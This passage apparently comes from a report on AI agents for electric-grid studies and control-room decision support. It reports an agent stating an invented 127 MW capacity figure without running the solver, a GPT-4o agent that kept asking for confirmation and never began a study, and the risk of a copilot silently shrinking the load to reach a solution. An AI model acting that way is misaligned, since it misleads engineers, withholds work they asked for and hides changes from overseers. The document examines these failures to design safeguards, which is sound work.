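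2. Solve the power flow without the data centre and run contingency analysis.
3. Add 150 MW of demand at the substation and raise generation to supply it.
4. Solve the power flow again and repeat the contingency analysis.
5. List every line that exceeds its limit, and by how much the data centre changed its load.

The solver calculates all the voltages and line loadings, while the language model handles the workflow and explains the results. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, uses this design. The system gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model tested, including small ones. The same solver does the calculations whichever model calls it, which helps explain this result.

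The division of work fails if the model answers without calling the solver. Shamseldein asked an agent running DeepSeek-R1 how much load one bus on a 118-bus grid could take. The agent answered about 127 MW without running a calculation, while the solver calculated a limit of 3.9 MW.

Some calls will fail, for example because the model used a bus number that does not exist. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair loop for such errors. A second model receives the original request, the failed code and the error message, and rewrites the code. The software runs the new version and repeats the process until the code works or the number of attempts reaches a set limit.

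Non-convergence needs more care than a coding error because it may mean that the grid can't supply 150 MW at that site, which is what the engineer needs to know. A good copilot could add the load in steps of 25 MW and report the largest load that solved. It should not shrink the data centre or add voltage-support equipment to get a solution without telling the engineer, because the result would describe a different project.

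Finally, the copilot drafts a report. It can copy a number wrongly or leave out an overload even when the calculation is correct, as *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) warns. The engineer therefore has to check the draft against the solver's output. Once the steps work for one site, the copilot can repeat them for others. *AgentiGrid* (2026) describes an agent that runs independent scenarios in parallel.

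Copilots can already operate industrial software. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (Etingov and Biswas, 2026) describes agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that operate PSS/E, a Siemens program many US planners use, through 21 approved functions. Given a single request, an agent set up a Texas test grid, simulated a 0.3-second short circuit and exported the response of ten generators. Versions using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both completed the study tasks. But Etingov and Biswas did not systematically repeat the tests or time an engineer on the same work, and they left contingency analysis, the main part of the data-centre study, for later.

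### How well agents do on tests

She and her colleagues tested their agent on 100 conversations, each with three requests about a grid of 5 to 39 buses. An OpenAI model on its own failed all 100 because none of its code ran in the simulator. The same model passed all 100 when the software gave it passages from the simulator's manual, worked examples and code templates.

Training the model on examples, without the manual, raised the pass rate only to 58%. That version also tended to lose earlier changes, passing 85% of first requests but 66% of third requests. An engineer who added a data centre and then asked about a second one could get an answer that left out the first.

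On a harder set of 164 conversations, the full system passed 61%. Nearly all the failures involved code that would have worked but did not match the pattern the grading program expected, so the 61% understates the system's performance. The researchers then added rules based on the failures and ran the same set again, and the system passed every conversation. Because they had already used these conversations to improve the system, the perfect score is weaker evidence of how well it would handle new requests.

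Shamseldein's agent, running DeepSeek-V3, chose the right function for 42 of 50 requests. The test measured only the choice of function, so an agent that chose correctly could still study the wrong case. In a smaller trial with eight complete requests, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation and never started a study.

Newer models have done better than these results on basic engineering. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests agents on 41 kinds of problem, from fault currents to generator schedules, and uses a program to check each answer against physical and operating limits. An agent running GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 40 of the 41 published problems and to all 41 new variants.

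Smaller and cheaper models still made serious errors, such as reporting a fault current a thousand times too small. Scores also depended on the surrounding software. GLM-4.6, an open model, averaged 0.78 out of 1 in one agent program and 0.44 in another. Utilities may prefer open models, which can run on their own computers and keep grid data private, so they can't assume that the best scores apply to the copilot they would use. Trashchenkov's test problems were also small, and none required an agent to operate professional grid software.

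Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to investigate. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 most damaging double outages on a 39-bus grid. Each agent could test only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers also ran simple scripts under the same limit. The table shows the average share of the worst 20 that each method tested and reported, across eight patterns of demand and generation.

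| Method | Worst outages found |
|---|---|
| Script that tests the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Script that combines three rankings | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The agents could call the same ranking that the best script used, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by testing the first 80 pairs in the ranking. Command-R found some severe outages but usually didn't submit a final answer. The agents could also have adjusted power plants' output to reduce the overloads, but none tried.

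A conventional solver could test all 1,035 pairs in seconds, so a copilot should run them all on a grid this small. The limit of 80 stands in for large grids, which have millions of pairs. Models newer than GPT-5.5 would probably score higher. Even so, an engineer who already has a good screening method should build it into the copilot instead of letting the model invent one.

*AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026), a longer study, gives a better idea of how much supervision agents need. Two agents simulated disturbances on an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 buses and produced an interconnection study report. The researchers listed ten errors. The agents' own checks caught two, including one in which the software had swapped conductance (G) and susceptance (B), the line properties in the power flow equations. An agent reported a third, a review of one report revealed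 a fourth, and the researchers caught the other six.

One researcher suspected a fault because a simulation was taking days, and the agent then examined the solver. The researchers sent the agents at least 63 messages, though more than half were routine check-ins. The researchers' list of errors can include only those that somebody noticed.

### A correct calculation of the wrong case

*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out that a study can be invalid even if every step ran without an error. The copilot may have started from the wrong operating conditions or ignored a solver warning, and its report will look the same as one from a valid study.

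In the data-centre example, suppose that the worst single outage pushes 440 MW onto a neighbouring line, and that half of the data centre's supply would also flow over that line:

440 + 0.5 × 150 = 515 MW

The line's summer limit is 500 MW, so it needs an upgrade. The table shows what the copilot might report if it made one mistake setting up the study. The numbers are invented.

| Set-up | Highest flow found | Limit used | Loading | Upgrade? |
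|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 515 MW | 500 MW | 103% | Yes |
| Winter model instead of summer | 480 MW | 575 MW | 83% | No |
| Worst outage missing from the list | 455 MW | 500 MW | 91% | No |
| 15-minute limit instead of the longer-term one | 515 MW | 550 MW | 94% | No |

Each of these mistakes could easily happen. The winter model, which has higher line limits, may have a file name much like the summer model's. An outage list may predate a line that entered service last year. Many lines also have several limits, because a line can carry more power for 15 minutes than for a whole day. In all four cases, the solver would do the arithmetic correctly, and the report could reproduce its results accurately.

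Finding the right data is itself difficult for agents. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 questions that require searching linked grid records and combining the results. The best model answered 74.2% correctly.

A copilot's default settings can also determine whether a project passes. By default, Shamseldein's agent rejects a project after contingency analysis only if the project causes a new failure. If a line would already be overloaded after some outage, a data centre that makes the overload worse can pass, unless the user turns on a stricter rule. That may be a reasonable way to decide which developer should pay for an upgrade, but an engineer who doesn't know about the setting could think a pass means the grid is secure.

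### Checking a copilot's work

A fixed template leaves the model fewer choices. For requests it recognises, the system built by She and colleagues writes code without the language model, by filling in a prepared script that has the steps in the right order. Its perfect score is therefore partly due to the templates. Etingov and Biswas give their agent written procedures that list the required inputs, the order of the calls and the checks to make. The procedures also require the agent to report missing or inconsistent data instead of making up a value.

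Shamseldein's system similarly sends every question about a bus's capacity straight to the solver, to prevent another invented figure like the 127 MW. It is unclear how much this rule helps, because in a test with eight such questions, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 called the solver every time even with the rule switched off. A larger test with more varied wording might show a difference.

Logs let an engineer trace a number in the report back to the calculation that produced it. Mylonas and colleagues record every call and its result, and credit an agent with finding a dangerous outage only if the log shows that the agent tested it. For the data centre, the log should include the name and version of the grid model, the outage list, the limits and any solver warnings. The engineer could then see that the copilot had opened a winter model, even if the season was missing from the report.

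Repeating a run exposes intermittent mistakes. GPT-5.5 averaged 30% in the outage search, but its results varied widely across the eight operating conditions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. If a copilot opened the wrong model at random in 5% of runs, and each task was run three times, all three runs would make that mistake in only about one task in 8,000. But if somebody had labelled the winter file "summer", all three runs would use the wrong file and agree with one another, so agreement between runs that share the same inputs is weak evidence that they are right.

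Another option is to repeat the study in different software. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) describes agents that compared power flow and contingency results from three programs, including PSS/E. Such a comparison can reveal a faulty conversion between file formats, but it can't reveal that the study used the wrong season if all three programs receive the same winter model.

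Independent validation rules can catch that kind of error. The test program from She and colleagues applies the requested changes itself, solves the case again and checks whether the results agree to within 0.0001. A utility could also write simple rules for its own studies. For the data-centre study, the rules might require the season in the model to match the request, total demand to rise by exactly 150 MW, every outage on the current approved list to have a result, and every limit to match the utility's master file. An ordinary program can enforce these rules and block the report if any rule is broken.

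The rules also need testing. On one of Trashchenkov's problems, three agents all correctly located a fault on the same section of line, but an error in the checking program caused it to mark them wrong. The program's self-test had missed the error because the reference solution used the same faulty code. A utility should therefore avoid building its checks from the copilot's code, and should test them on cases that an engineer has solved separately.

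Engineers can also approve the set-up before the copilot runs anything. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a system with such checkpoints for transmission operators, whose studies involve large networks, confidential data and strict procedures. An engineer could check the season, outage list and limits for the data-centre study in a few minutes. If the engineer checked them only after the report was finished, any mistake would mean running the study again.

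## Decision support for operators in real time

Control-room operators have far less time than planners to check a result, so they need a quick way to test an AI tool's advice against software they already trust.

### What a control room already has

Operators watch the grid around the clock (*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Most of their data comes through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a network that collects readings from substations every few seconds and carries commands back to switches and power plants. Some substations also have phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, often 30 times a second or more.

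Readings contain errors, and meters sometimes fail. A program called a state estimator finds the voltages and angles, x, that best fit all the readings together. It minimises

Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should show if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Suppose two meters on the same line read 100 MW and 104 MW, and the second has twice the typical error of the first. Ignoring losses, the best estimate is 100.8 MW, much closer to the better meter. If one of several meters read zero while the others agreed on about 100 MW, the software would flag it as faulty.

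Contingency analysis then runs on the estimated state. Another program, economic dispatch, sets each plant's output by solving a simplified optimal power flow problem. It minimises Σ cᵢpᵢ, where plant i produces pᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per megawatt-hour.

The alarm system reports readings outside their normal range. One damaged line can set off dozens of alarms because it changes voltages and flows at many substations. Kroposki (2025) points out in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can cause many alarms. Extreme weather is much harder to handle. In February 2021, demand in Texas reached 69 GW, compared with 57 GW at a typical winter peak and 67 GW at an extreme one. Operators had to cut off millions of customers to prevent the grid from collapsing.

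### Finding real faults among the alarms

An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them. It might flag a transformer that is heating up faster than expected for its load, even though no reading has crossed an alarm limit. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists this kind of detection among the uses of grid foundation models.

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 intervals. A detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. In a million intervals there are 100 faults, of which it catches 99, and 999,900 normal intervals, in which it raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

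99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

With five-minute intervals, one such detector raises about three false alarms a day and catches a real fault about once every five weeks. If a grid had 500 of them, operators would get about one false alarm a minute. Accuracy is a misleading measure because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

The false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000, for half the alarms to be real. Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm could achieve this while still catching 98% of faults, if both detectors had the same error rates and made their errors independently. But two detectors that read the same faulty meter will make the same mistake, so the second should use different data, such as a neighbouring substation's voltage or camera footage.

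The original detector can still be useful. Its alarm raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to about 1%, which is enough to justify an automatic check but not to interrupt the operator.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

After detecting a problem, operators must decide how to respond. In an invented example, a town gets its power from a cheap, distant plant over three lines. Line 1 has half the impedance of each of the others, so it carries half the power, and lines 2 and 3 carry a quarter each. Line 1 can safely carry 50 MW, and the others 100 MW each. A local plant can also supply the town for $30 more per megawatt-hour.

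The town uses 70 MW in the afternoon, and the grid could lose any one line without overloading the others. An AI tool uses the state estimate and weather data to forecast demand of 120 MW by evening, which would put 60 MW on line 1. It then lists possible actions and runs a power flow for each, with all lines in service and with each line out in turn.

| Action | Highest line loading | Highest loading after losing one line | Extra cost per hour |
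|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 120% | 160% | $0 |
| Run the local plant at 20 MW | 100% | 133% | $600 |
| Run the local plant at 45 MW | 75% | 100% | $1,350 |
| Switch off line 1 | 60% | 120% | $0 |
| Switch off line 1 and run the local plant at 20 MW | 50% | 100% | $600 |

Switching off line 1 removes the overload at no cost because the other two lines have plenty of spare capacity. But losing one of them would then overload the other. The cheapest option that avoids both overloads is to switch off line 1 and run the local plant at 20 MW, which costs $750 an hour less than relying on the local plant alone.

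A useful explanation of a recommendation would identify which line is at risk and when, give the certainty of the forecast, and show why cheaper actions would fail. For example, if demand could reach 130 MW, the local plant would have to supply 30 MW of that. The operator can test the recommendation in the existing contingency software before accepting, changing or rejecting it.

### What DOE asked operations teams to build

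The operations focus area in the RFA covers every step from measurement to recommendation. The tools should also use traffic on the networks that control grid equipment, so they could detect a breaker that opens without a matching command from the control room, a possible sign of an equipment fault or an intruder.

DOE requires that operators be able to both understand and validate the recommendations. A sentence in plain English may be enough for them to understand a recommendation, but to validate it they need evidence they can test, such as the forecast and the predicted line loadings. DOE set no maximum false alarm rate or response time for this focus area, and did not specifically require the demonstration to include working operators.

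### AURORA-AI in Alaska

The University of Alaska Fairbanks leads AURORA-AI, a project for remote microgrids, which are small local grids with no connection to a larger network. Alaska has more than 200 of them. *UAF leads AI project to strengthen Alaska's rural power grids* (Bult-Ito, 2026) reports an award of $725,000, close to the Phase I maximum. The partners are Colorado State University, the National Laboratory of the Rockies and Cordova Electric Cooperative.

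The project will combine detailed utility data with a digital twin of the grid. AI will forecast demand, detect abnormal conditions and help operators decide how to use the available generators and batteries. The university's Alaska Center for Energy and Power will build the data systems, connect the digital twin and run the demonstration.

The electric cooperative in Cordova, a fishing town, gets much of its power from rivers. At its Power Creek plant, an inflatable barrier diverts water to the turbines. The plant stores little water, so its output depends on the river's flow. When the flow is too low or demand jumps, the cooperative needs batteries or diesel generators to cover the gap.

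Better forecasts could reduce diesel use by giving operators the confidence to leave a generator off. A hypothetical utility that runs a diesel generator at 300 kilowatts for 1,000 hours a year, purely as a precaution, would burn about 23,000 gallons at 13 kilowatt-hours per gallon. If better forecasts made a fifth of those hours unnecessary and the river could supply the missing energy, the utility would save about 4,600 gallons a year. The university expects AURORA-AI to save diesel but has not announced a target.

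Microgrids are a demanding place to test such tools because no neighbouring grid can help when a generator fails. They are also simpler than a regional grid, since an operator with a few generators has far fewer options than one at PJM. Success in Cordova would therefore be better evidence that the tools work in other remote communities than that they work on large grids. Richard Wies, who leads the project, hopes the tools will be useful on isolated grids around the world.

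### The Pacific Northwest project

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) leads the project on electromagnetic transient simulations. Its project description describes SwiftFlow-EMT as a tool for planning and interconnection studies. In its July announcement, PNNL (2026) described the aim more broadly as better decisions in planning and operating the power system, which could include control-room use.

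The tool combines a foundation model that approximates the simulations with an AI copilot that prepares the data, runs the studies and interprets the results. The model is meant to screen many cases quickly and pick out those that need a full simulation. It would approximate the whole of a small network. On a large one, it would cover only the area of interest, such as the surroundings of a new data centre, and a simpler simulation would handle the rest.

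Marcelo Elizondo and Xiaoli Duan's team plans to train the model on detailed simulations of many grids, operating conditions and equipment failures, along with data from a hardware testbed. In Phase I, the team will build a small version for selected uses and aims to reach technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which typically means the main components work together in a laboratory.

SwiftFlow-EMT could still help operators indirectly, though they will not be able to ask it what to do about an alarm. Engineers use transient studies to set some of the limits operators must stay within, such as how much power can flow into an area with many solar farms. With faster studies, engineers might cover more conditions and replace a single cautious limit with several more precise ones.

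### Other operations projects

Oklahoma State University's GRID-OPS-AI most closely fits DOE's description of an operations tool. Oklahoma State University (2026) says the tool will recommend how to reconfigure the grid, dispatch resources and restore power after an outage, and will explain each recommendation in plain language. Project leader Hamid Pouya calls it "decision support, not autopilot". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Oklahoma Electric Cooperative and the technology company SkyHelm are partners, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric is providing additional data.

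The project's title describes its AI as "distributionally robust", which means that it allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The general method chooses the action a that solves

minₐ max_P E_P[cost(a)]

where P is any probability distribution that is reasonably consistent with the data, and E_P is the expected cost under it. Suppose a cooperative can pay $10,000 to keep a backup generator ready for an evening. Without it, a surge in demand would cause an outage costing $200,000. If the chance of a surge is 4%, the expected loss is $8,000, so the backup isn't worth buying. But if the data are consistent with anything from 2% to 8%, the worst expected loss is $16,000, and the robust choice is to pay. If the range is too wide, this method makes the operator pay for protection that is rarely needed.

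The team will install its AI in a SkyHelm platform that Oklahoma Electric Cooperative already uses, and compare its cost, speed, reliability and resilience with current practice. This is a better test than one on an artificial network, although few serious storms may occur during the nine-month project.

The title DOE lists for Siemens Energy's project refers to "autonomous" control of the network's layout, which may mean that software acts by itself or only that it finds the options by itself. The town example shows why the University of Arkansas's work on attacks is needed, since an attacker could hide the coming overload by making evening demand look like 75 MW.

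PNNL also lists an MIT-led project on uncertainty in grid planning and operations. It is not on the July list, so DOE probably added it in October. Despite its title, the work is mainly about deciding what to build.

### Switching lines in simulators

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on switching, or topology control, in which an operator switches off a line or changes how lines connect inside a substation. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* treats these actions as free because no power plant has to change its output, but switching wears out equipment.

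The number of options grows very quickly. If a substation has two busbars (the metal bars that join its lines) and ten connected lines, generators or loads, there are 512 ways to divide them between the bars. With 20 such substations, an operator has about 10,000 options that change a single substation and about 50 million that change two.

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones lead to good results. The French grid operator RTE built the simulator Grid2Op for this purpose and uses it in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The agent controls a grid in five-minute steps while demand and renewable output change. In some versions, an opponent also disconnects lines. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a line that stays overloaded may disconnect, which pushes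 its power onto other lines. If the agent lets this spread, the grid can black out, which ends the run.

Dorfer and colleagues won the 2022 competition with a method based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Their agent looked ahead through possible sequences of switching actions. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) reports that the agent reduced the average amount of redispatch, or changes to plants' output, by 60%.

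*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) also builds on AlphaZero. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) covers both switching and plant output, the combination that worked best in the town example. A rollout-based method simulates what would happen after each candidate action and picks the one with the best outcome.

Simpler methods compete with reinforcement learning. A conference abstract in *Wind & Solar Track* describes a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best plans found so far. In tests on past congestion in a model of a real grid, it relieved more than other search methods did with the same number of power flow calculations. It did best when it changed pairs of closely linked substations together.

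An operator may also need only a few alternative layouts. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) identified the four that came up most often over 365 time steps. The original layout was usually best when demand was low, and the alternatives when the grid was congested. Engineers could study a short list like this in advance, which would make each recommendation easier to check.

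None of this shows that an agent is ready to control a real grid. Grid2Op calculates steady power flows but does not simulate the brief disturbances that switching can cause. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* stresses that operators must be able to audit an agent's recommendations. Policy distillation can help by training a simpler model, whose rules people can inspect, to imitate the agent.

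### Trials closer to the control room

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, uses AI agents to review planned outages. Each day CAISO receives more than 500 new requests to take generation out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that reviewing one day's outages takes about 40 hours of analyst time. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO.

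Every night, the agents analyze more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. They check the requests against grid models, market effects and past outages, and flag anything unusual. Another agent monitors critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

Khuhro does not report how often the agents miss a problem or how much of the 40 hours they save. If reviewers still spent one minute on each of 700 requests, they would need almost 12 hours, which is well under 40 hours but far more than eight minutes. The best-documented part of the system also works the night before, when people have time to correct a mistake.

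Researchers at PNNL are building agents that follow the steps an experienced operator might take. An agent looks for overloads and voltage problems, finds the paths the power could take, checks what the generators can do, and reruns contingency analysis on its proposed action. The operator can then rely on a conventional calculation as well as the agent's reasoning.

Some AI tools act without waiting for an operator. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes software that responds in real time to changes in supply and demand. The team tested it in simulations, then on grid hardware in a laboratory, and then at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Voltage control is better suited to automation than most emergency decisions because each adjustment is small and engineers can set fixed limits on it.

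Researchers could test whether a tool's advice helps operators by putting them through the same simulated emergencies with and without it, deliberately making the advice wrong in some, and comparing response times, overloads and mistakes. A June presentation from ESIG (2026), a nonprofit for grid engineers, lists early work on a "Control Room of the Future Testbed", which could suit such trials.

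### Is a 10% gain plausible?

The switching results fall far short of DOE's target of a 10% improvement in cost. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, changing the layout of a congested test grid reduced generation costs by 0.101%, about a hundredth of the target. The 60% reduction in Dorfer and colleagues' test applied only to redispatch, which is usually a small part of the total cost of generation.

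National figures also suggest that operations tools alone could not achieve 10%. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that congestion cost US customers about $11.5 billion in 2023. Eliminating congestion would therefore save only about 2% of US electricity spending.

Better forecasts and schedules can also save money. But if fuel and other costs that dispatch can change make up 30% of a bill, operators would have to cut those costs by a third to lower the bill by 10%. Savings that large are unlikely because grid operators already use optimisation software for dispatch. They are more likely on an isolated microgrid that burns expensive diesel.

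The 10% target for reliability is more plausible, at least on some local grids. Utilities often measure reliability by the average time each customer spends without power in a year. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers for two hours, a total of 120,000 customer-minutes. If software finds a way to restore 600 of them through another line after ten minutes, the total falls to 54,000, a reduction of 55%. If such faults caused a fifth of all outage time, the average customer's outage time would fall by 11%. The utility would need remotely controlled switches and spare capacity on the other line, and it would gain less if it already automates this.

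Major storms limit how much software can shorten outages. According to the EIA, the average US customer lost power for about 11 hours in 2024, and hurricanes accounted for about 80% of that time. Software can help crews make repairs in a better order, but the crews still have to replace broken poles.

Software can also share out power better during a shortage. In *Data-Driven Outage Management Scheme for Enabling Resilience*, Bajagain, Poudel and colleagues (2025) simulated rolling blackouts under the conditions of the 2021 Texas storm. Compared with the usual practice of cutting off a whole local line at a time, using smart-meter data improved the use of the available power by 41.8%. This gain is large, but it applies to a rare emergency and does not mean 41.8% fewer outages over a year.

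Preventing a regional blackout might be the most valuable benefit and the hardest to measure. If such a blackout happens once every 20 years, several years without one provide almost no evidence about whether a tool has reduced the risk.

### Relying too much on advice

An operator who sees good advice every day may stop checking it. If a tool makes 200 recommendations a month and two are wrong, most checks will seem like wasted effort, particularly on a busy shift.

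Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. Trained grid operators would probably do better than students, but they could make the same kind of mistake.

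Over-reliance also weakens human oversight as a safeguard. One suggestion from the panel that Khuhro describes was to keep people involved as a second line of defence against missed events. Suppose a tool misses 1% of serious events and an operator who watches independently misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.1%. But if the operator looks for trouble only when the tool raises an alarm, both will miss the full 1%.

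Keeping the existing alarms and contingency analysis independent of the AI would preserve some of that protection. For decisions that aren't urgent, the software could ask operators to record their own choice before it shows a recommendation. It could also withhold advice when conditions differ from those in its training data. An earlier review by PNNL recommends interfaces that let people check an AI system's results while staying actively involved.

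When an AI system makes a bad recommendation, utilities also need to be able to find out what happened. An expert interviewed by Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* said most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. A New York audit of utilities' AI use warned of the risk in a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. If utilities logged each recommendation, its inputs and the operator's response, they could look for wrong advice and for advice that operators accept too quickly.

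Operators also need practice to recognise bad advice. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* notes that experienced operators have little time to teach newcomers, and suggests that an AI assistant could help trainees explore grid simulations. Trainees who always work with the assistant may never learn to manage without it, so a utility should run drills in which the tool is unavailable or wrong.

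Operators have the least time to check a tool's advice during an emergency, so the tool can help by giving that advice beforehand. In the town example, it could recommend the evening switching plan in the afternoon, along with a response to the loss of each line. The operator could test these plans in conventional software while demand was still 70 MW. If a line failed after demand had risen to 120 MW, the operator could use a response that had already passed the test.

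## Planning for uncertain demand and extreme weather

At least two Genesis Mission teams are building AI that helps grid planners test their plans against many possible futures. Planners need this because a decision on a new transmission line depends on demand ten or more years ahead, which nobody can forecast reliably. The forecasts that control-room operators use are usually close, but they cover only the next few hours.

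### Why one forecast is not enough

Planners traditionally took the hour of highest demand from recent years, scaled it up for expected growth, and checked that the grid could meet it. Mort Webster, an energy engineer at Pennsylvania State University, told the Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment that this method had worked for 50 years. Demand grew where people lived, so planners knew roughly where the power had to go. Now a group of data centres might open in northern Virginia or in Cleveland, and each location would need different lines. A new line stays in use for 30 to 50 years, and it takes so long to build that utilities have to commit before the data-centre companies do.

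The grid is no longer always at greatest risk when demand is highest. In February 2021, cold weather in Texas raised demand for heating and froze gas wells and wind turbines at the same time. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on an ordinary sunny afternoon, after rising voltage caused power plants to disconnect one after another.

Many of the risks planners consider vary together. Drought reduces hydropower and the water available to cool other power plants, and dry soil makes heat waves hotter. Heat increases air conditioning use and reduces the power that lines and gas turbines can deliver. Over longer periods, fuel prices and new technology, such as cheaper batteries, affect which plants companies build.

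Suppose a very hot summer and a very dry year each have a 10% chance. If they were unrelated, both would happen in 1% of years. If half of all very hot summers fall in very dry years, both happen in 5% of years, so a planner who treated them as unrelated would underestimate the chance of both fivefold.

FERC's Order No. 1920, issued in 2024, requires transmission providers to plan at least 20 years ahead and to consider at least three scenarios. Three scenarios cover very few of the possible futures, because six uncertain factors with five possible levels each make 15,625 combinations, and ten make nearly 10 million.

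### Searching through possible futures

To cover more of these combinations, planners start by sampling them, keeping related factors such as heat and drought linked. Weather records and simulations show roughly how often each kind of weather occurs. Data-centre growth has no comparable record, so planners may sample its plausible range evenly.

The next step is to work out what happens in each future, and this is where computing time runs short. A capacity expansion model chooses which power plants and lines to build by solving

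minₓ [ C(x) + Σₛ πₛ Q(x, s) ]

where x is a set of investments, C(x) is what they cost, πₛ is the probability of scenario s, and Q(x, s) is the cost of running the resulting grid in that scenario. Calculating Q can mean simulating many hours of operation. If studying one future took six hours, studying all 15,625 would take almost 11 years on one computer.

In *Learning a Non-linear Surrogate Model for Multistage Stochastic Transmission Planning*, Schmitt, Pourahmadi and colleagues (2026) replaced the slowest part of the planning calculation with neural networks trained to estimate the expected operating cost. They then rewrote the networks as constraints in the optimisation problem, so a conventional solver could still search for the best investments. They say this makes it possible to run stress tests that would otherwise need too much computing.

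The planner then looks for the conditions under which a plan fails, using a technique called scenario discovery that researchers at RAND developed. Suppose a plan leads to power shortages in 400 of 10,000 simulated futures. A search program finds that the plan fails in 280 of the 350 futures that combine more than 8 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres with a severe winter gas shortage. This pair of conditions covers 70% of the failures (280 of 400), and the plan fails in 80% of the futures that meet both conditions (280 of 350). The planner would then look for a second set of conditions to explain the other 120 failures.

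The planner then takes a few futures from each group back to the full planning model, runs power flow and contingency analysis on them, and reports a range of results. The table gives invented results for a region considering one large new line.

| New data-centre demand | Yearly chance of a shortage without the line | Yearly chance with the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 GW | 0.5% | 0.1% |
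| 15 GW | 4% | 0.3% |

The line is hard to justify if demand grows by 5 GW but easy if it grows by 15 GW. Averaging the rows would hide this difference and require probabilities for data-centre growth that nobody has.

### The Arizona State project

Karen Fisher-Vanden of Arizona State University leads the Genesis project that most closely follows this method. She and her co-investigators plan to assess thousands of scenarios that differ in energy demand, new technology and extreme weather, and to identify those that matter most for reliability. The co-investigators, according to ASU News, are Julia Szinai of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Casey Burleyson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Renee Obringer and Mort Webster of Pennsylvania State University, and Patricia Hidalgo-Gonzalez of the University of California San Diego.

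The team will build an AI emulator of a detailed capacity expansion model. The emulator will explore many more futures than the slower original could, and select a small set for detailed planning studies. The first case study covers the northeastern United States. PNNL says the team will build on partnerships with several grid operators, including PJM and New York's, so that the operators can use the method themselves.

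To choose the scenarios, the team will use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one thing depends on others. Suppose that gas prices have a 30% chance of being high. Companies build a lot of wind power in 70% of futures with high gas prices and 20% of the others. The overall chance of a lot of wind power is then

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%

Planners can also use the network to infer the likely causes of an outcome. In futures with a lot of wind power, the chance that gas prices were high is 0.21 / 0.35, or 60%. Planners can inspect and challenge each of these probabilities, which is much harder with an ordinary neural network.

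*Generation and Balancing Capacity in Future Electric Power Systems* (2025) presents an earlier network of this kind, which links external factors to the mix of power plants, then to the amount of controllable power, and finally to four scenarios for managing the grid. The network uses estimates from 15 experts. Most of its variables have only two values. Controllable power, for example, is either below 13 GW or at least 13 GW. This keeps the network easy to read, but it treats 13 GW and 20 GW as the same. The Arizona State team may need finer categories to see where a grid starts to fail.

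The team wants its small set of scenarios to represent the thousands it came from and to include the most critical ones. These aims can conflict. If 10 scenarios in 10,000 lead to a blackout, five chosen to resemble the whole set as closely as possible will probably include none of those 10.

In a separate project, Webster and his Penn State colleague Anirudh Subramanyam combine a statistical model of how likely each set of conditions is with a physical model of the grid. They aim to give planners a ranked list of about ten scenarios that could make the grid fail. Webster says failures tend to fall into a few groups with similar patterns. If a planner adds enough transmission to handle one example from a group, the grid should also withstand most of the others.

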